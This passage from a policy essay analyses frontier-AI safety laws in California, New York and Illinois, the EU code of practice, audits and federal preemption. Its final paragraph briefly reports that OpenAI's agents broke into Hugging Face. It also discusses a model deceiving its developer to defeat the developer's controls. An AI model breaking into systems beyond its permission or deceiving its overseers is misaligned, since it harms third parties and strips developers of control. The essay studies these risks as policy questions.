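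1. Write a framework covering ten subjects, such as how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside evaluators.
2. Publish the framework and follow it.
3. Publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the risks it assessed, the results and the part that outside evaluators played.
4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risks it has assessed from using its models internally, normally every three months.
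5. Tell the same office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

Only California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks these rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

The other states changed some details. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed.

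| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
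| Who pays for oversight | No charge to developers | Large developers | Large developers |

The charges in New York and Illinois create little of the economic dependence described earlier. The large developers split the cost of running the system, so if one left New York, the others would cover its share and the state would lose nothing.

### Who decides whether a framework is good enough

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The requirement to comply makes the company's promises legally binding, but the company decides what those promises are.

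Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that gives a beginner useful help with a biological weapon, and another promises only that its chief executive will consider the test results before a release. Both then release models that fail the same test. The first developer has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although their models pose the same danger to the public. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the first developer to promise less.

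Neither California nor New York sets a minimum level of safety, and no California official has to approve a framework. California's attorney general can sue if the framework leaves out a required subject, or if the company makes a misleading statement about its risks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. New York goes slightly further by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, so a vague framework could comply with California's law but violate New York's.

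The California legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. It wanted to hold every large developer to that practice and make the reporting consistent. VINnews reported that Anthropic called the rules "practical safeguards" that made official what many companies were already doing voluntarily. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had made a similar prediction, that large companies would want the law to codify their existing conduct. But three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to a legislative analysis (California Legislature, 2025). Anthropic was the only major developer that had backed the bill, though Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry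 Tastes*.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it tests its models and what safeguards they need. In earlier versions, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Transformer reported that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

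If the old pledge had been part of Anthropic's framework under SB 53, carrying on without adequate safeguards would have broken the law while the pledge stood. To remove it, Anthropic would have had to publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making the change. It might have argued that pausing alone lets less careful companies take the lead. It would not have had to convince anyone in the state government, and the attorney general could not have ordered it to restore the pledge. After the change, Anthropic would have been legally bound only by its new, weaker promise.

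The 30 days also start when the change is made, so a company could apparently loosen its framework, release a model under the looser terms a week later, and explain the change three weeks after that. Requiring notice before a change takes effect would give officials and the press time to object, and would be a small burden on companies except in an emergency.

SB 53 may not have applied to the rewrite, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for California and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The law defines a framework broadly, so a lawyer could argue that the policy counts as one too. If it does not, a company can put its modest promises in the document the attorney general enforces and its ambitious ones elsewhere. The law's ban on misleading statements would still cover both documents.

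Letting companies withdraw promises easily has an advantage, because a company would probably not pledge to pause if it could never take the pledge back. Some early pledges will also turn out to be mistaken, and a company should be able to replace a test that no longer works without waiting for a legislature. But SB 53 treats adopting a better test the same way as abandoning a safeguard. A legislature could let companies strengthen their frameworks freely and require a public official's consent before they weaken them, though that official would need enough expertise to tell the two kinds of change apart.

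### The European code of practice

The EU also relies on frameworks that companies write, but its AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". One way developers can show that they have done so is to follow a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes its own framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

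Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code, and about a thousand participants could comment, but developers had their own workshops with the chairs. This makes Birhane and colleagues' complaint that successive drafts grew weaker plausible, although the chairs may also have dropped requirements that would not have worked. The companies also had influence because the code was voluntary and would have been of little use if none of them signed it. Meta refused to sign after the code came out in July 2025.

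Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If a company that had signed the code dropped a pledge to pause, the Commission could ask whether its remaining safeguards were enough, a question California's attorney general can't raise in court. But the Commission still has to be able to judge the answer, and much of the evidence will come from the company.

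The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code, particularly as technical standards emerge. Companies would then have to decide whether to accept the new version, which gives them influence over revisions as well. The Commission has more freedom to change the law's scope. The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can change that figure itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

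Other parts of the AI Act have proved easy to delay. An "omnibus" law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review. Many of those duties would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. One sensible reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, but Europe loosened the timetable before it had seen whether the rules worked. The postponement did not cover general-purpose models.

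### Revising the state laws

In the American states, a company can change its framework whenever it likes, while the government needs a new law to change most of the rules around it:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's framework | The company | The company | The company |
| The computing threshold | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature |
| New reporting duties | The legislature | The state's AI office, by regulation | The legislature |
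| First official advice on updating the law | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

California's yearly review is a good idea, but it can't change the law. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), the Department of Technology must consider whether the law still covers the right models and companies, and can only recommend changes to the legislature. If the computing threshold stopped catching dangerous models, the department could report this in its next review, but the threshold would stay the same until legislators passed a bill and the governor signed it.

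An earlier version of SB 53 would have been easier to update because it let the attorney general redefine which models it covered. Legislators removed that provision and another that required outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The bill's successive versions do not show who asked for these cuts, so they cannot establish that companies were responsible.

There is better evidence of industry influence in New York. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that pressure from technology companies helped reduce the requirements the legislature had passed. California's text replaced much of the original, although some of New York's own provisions survived, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed the amended version in March 2026 (*New York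 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The industry's influence meets one part of Wei and colleagues' test for capture. The other part, that the outcome went against the public interest, is harder to show, because a state could reasonably prefer a rule that matched California's to a stricter one of its own.

Copying makes the laws harder to change later, however. Once several states use the same definitions and the same ten subjects, a state that changes its own version creates work for every developer and loses the benefit of a shared standard. This is the coordination effect in Pierson's account of path dependence. So far it has not been strong enough to stop states from making changes. Illinois kept California's basic design but added compulsory audits just over nine months after Newsom signed California's law, which did not require them.

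New York can also revise its requirements without passing another act. Its AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make regulations and consider new reporting duties, such as what a company must disclose after an incident. Those duties would give the office more information, but these powers do not clearly allow it to reject a weak framework.

None of the three laws has an expiry date for its main duties. Congress used the 2007 renewal of drug fees to strengthen the FDA, and a similar deadline would make state legislators review these laws. But the drug companies needed the fees to be renewed, whereas AI developers might be happy to see a safety law lapse. A deadline would be safer if the old duties stayed in force until legislators had voted on new ones.

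### Audits in Illinois and California

An Illinois auditor has to check whether a developer has followed its framework and met the law's other publication duties. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, such as whether the people responsible for safety have real authority, but does not have to say whether the framework is strict enough. In the earlier example, the auditor could report that the second company's chief executive had considered the test results, as promised.

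The Illinois bill protects auditors better than the White House accord does. Auditors must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including material the developer has cut from its public documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises, limit the auditor's note-taking, and redact the report before publishing it.

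California took a different approach in September 2026, with two laws that help create a market for AI audits without requiring anyone to buy one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations by January 2028. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it a "voluntary flexible framework", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

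Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic had endorsed both bills and that OpenAI announced its support hours before Newsom signed them. Developers have little reason to object to SB 813's audits because they can decline them, and a company that accepts one may even benefit. Under the bill's text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court can consider an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

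SB 813 also has the most demanding revision clause of these state laws. The agency must regularly review its criteria and update them as technology and good practice change, without going back to the legislature. In June the bill would have given a new state commission a role, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final version leaves the work to an existing agency. That agency must hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The competitors may correct one another's claims, as Callander hopes, but they may also agree on criteria that suit them all.

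If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have criteria and qualified auditors, so the voluntary system could make a stricter law easier to pass. The system could equally become a reason to keep audits voluntary. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system would work, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### The fight over preemption

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". A later policy document calls for preempting state AI laws, including those on how companies develop AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as likely targets. An executive order can't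 repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs help from the courts or Congress.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies sell the same model in every state and should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. Each new law adds legal fees and deadlines, which burden small companies most. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork.

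The patchwork argument is weaker against these three laws than against state AI laws in general. The three cover the same large companies and require nearly the same framework, so one document could probably satisfy them all. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. A startup with $20 million in revenue is exempt from most of the duties, however much computing power it uses. But a fourth state could still pass a law that conflicts with the others.

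The states accept part of the argument. SB 53 blocks California's cities and counties from making their own rules on the same risks, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares it with an Illinois law that also reserves the subject for the state. If a city is too small to regulate a frontier developer, a state may be too, since its emergency office has no classified intelligence and no laboratory for testing models. A well-funded national regulator would almost certainly do the job better.

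The main argument against blocking state AI laws is that Congress has not created a federal framework. Newsom defended California's role particularly "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If Congress blocked the state laws now, developers would be left with only the voluntary accord and whatever the White House asked of them. States can also try different rules and learn from the results. Without Illinois, nobody would find out how compulsory audits of AI developers work in practice.

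State laws also put pressure on Congress, as they did before the 2016 chemicals reform. If Congress revives the bargain in the draft Great American AI Act, it could let each state rule stand until a federal rule on the same subject is in force, as the chemicals law does.

State laws already contain a small version of this. California may let a developer report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois would also require the federal system to include equivalent audits. Companies then avoid duplicate work, and state safeguards stay in place until federal replacements exist.

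### What disclosure can teach a regulator

The best defence of these laws is that legislators did not know enough to write detailed ones. A list of compulsory tests written in 2025 might be out of date by now, and states had few people who could have written it. Companies knew more about their models than anyone else. A state could start with what the industry knew by requiring companies to publish their methods and results, then write stricter rules once it understood more.

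This gives California a clear advantage over the EPA under the 1976 chemicals law, which required the agency to have evidence of danger before it could demand safety data. California receives summaries of risk assessments routinely. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. If four developers hold back models that can plan a cyberattack and a fifth does not, legislators can consider making the four companies' practice a minimum standard and can question the fifth about its choice. Employees who work on serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation, so the state has at least one source of information that the company does not control.

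Officials may not learn much. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to test a model, so the office has few ways to find out if a company has chosen flattering results. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and reports of incidents and internal risks are exempt from public records requests. The public will get only a yearly summary without company names, starting in January 2027.

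The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, if the catastrophe kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. There were no reports of either kind of harm after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The only other part of the definition that might have required OpenAI to report the break-in covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls. That part applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that neither condition was met, and officials would probably have needed OpenAI's own records to answer them.
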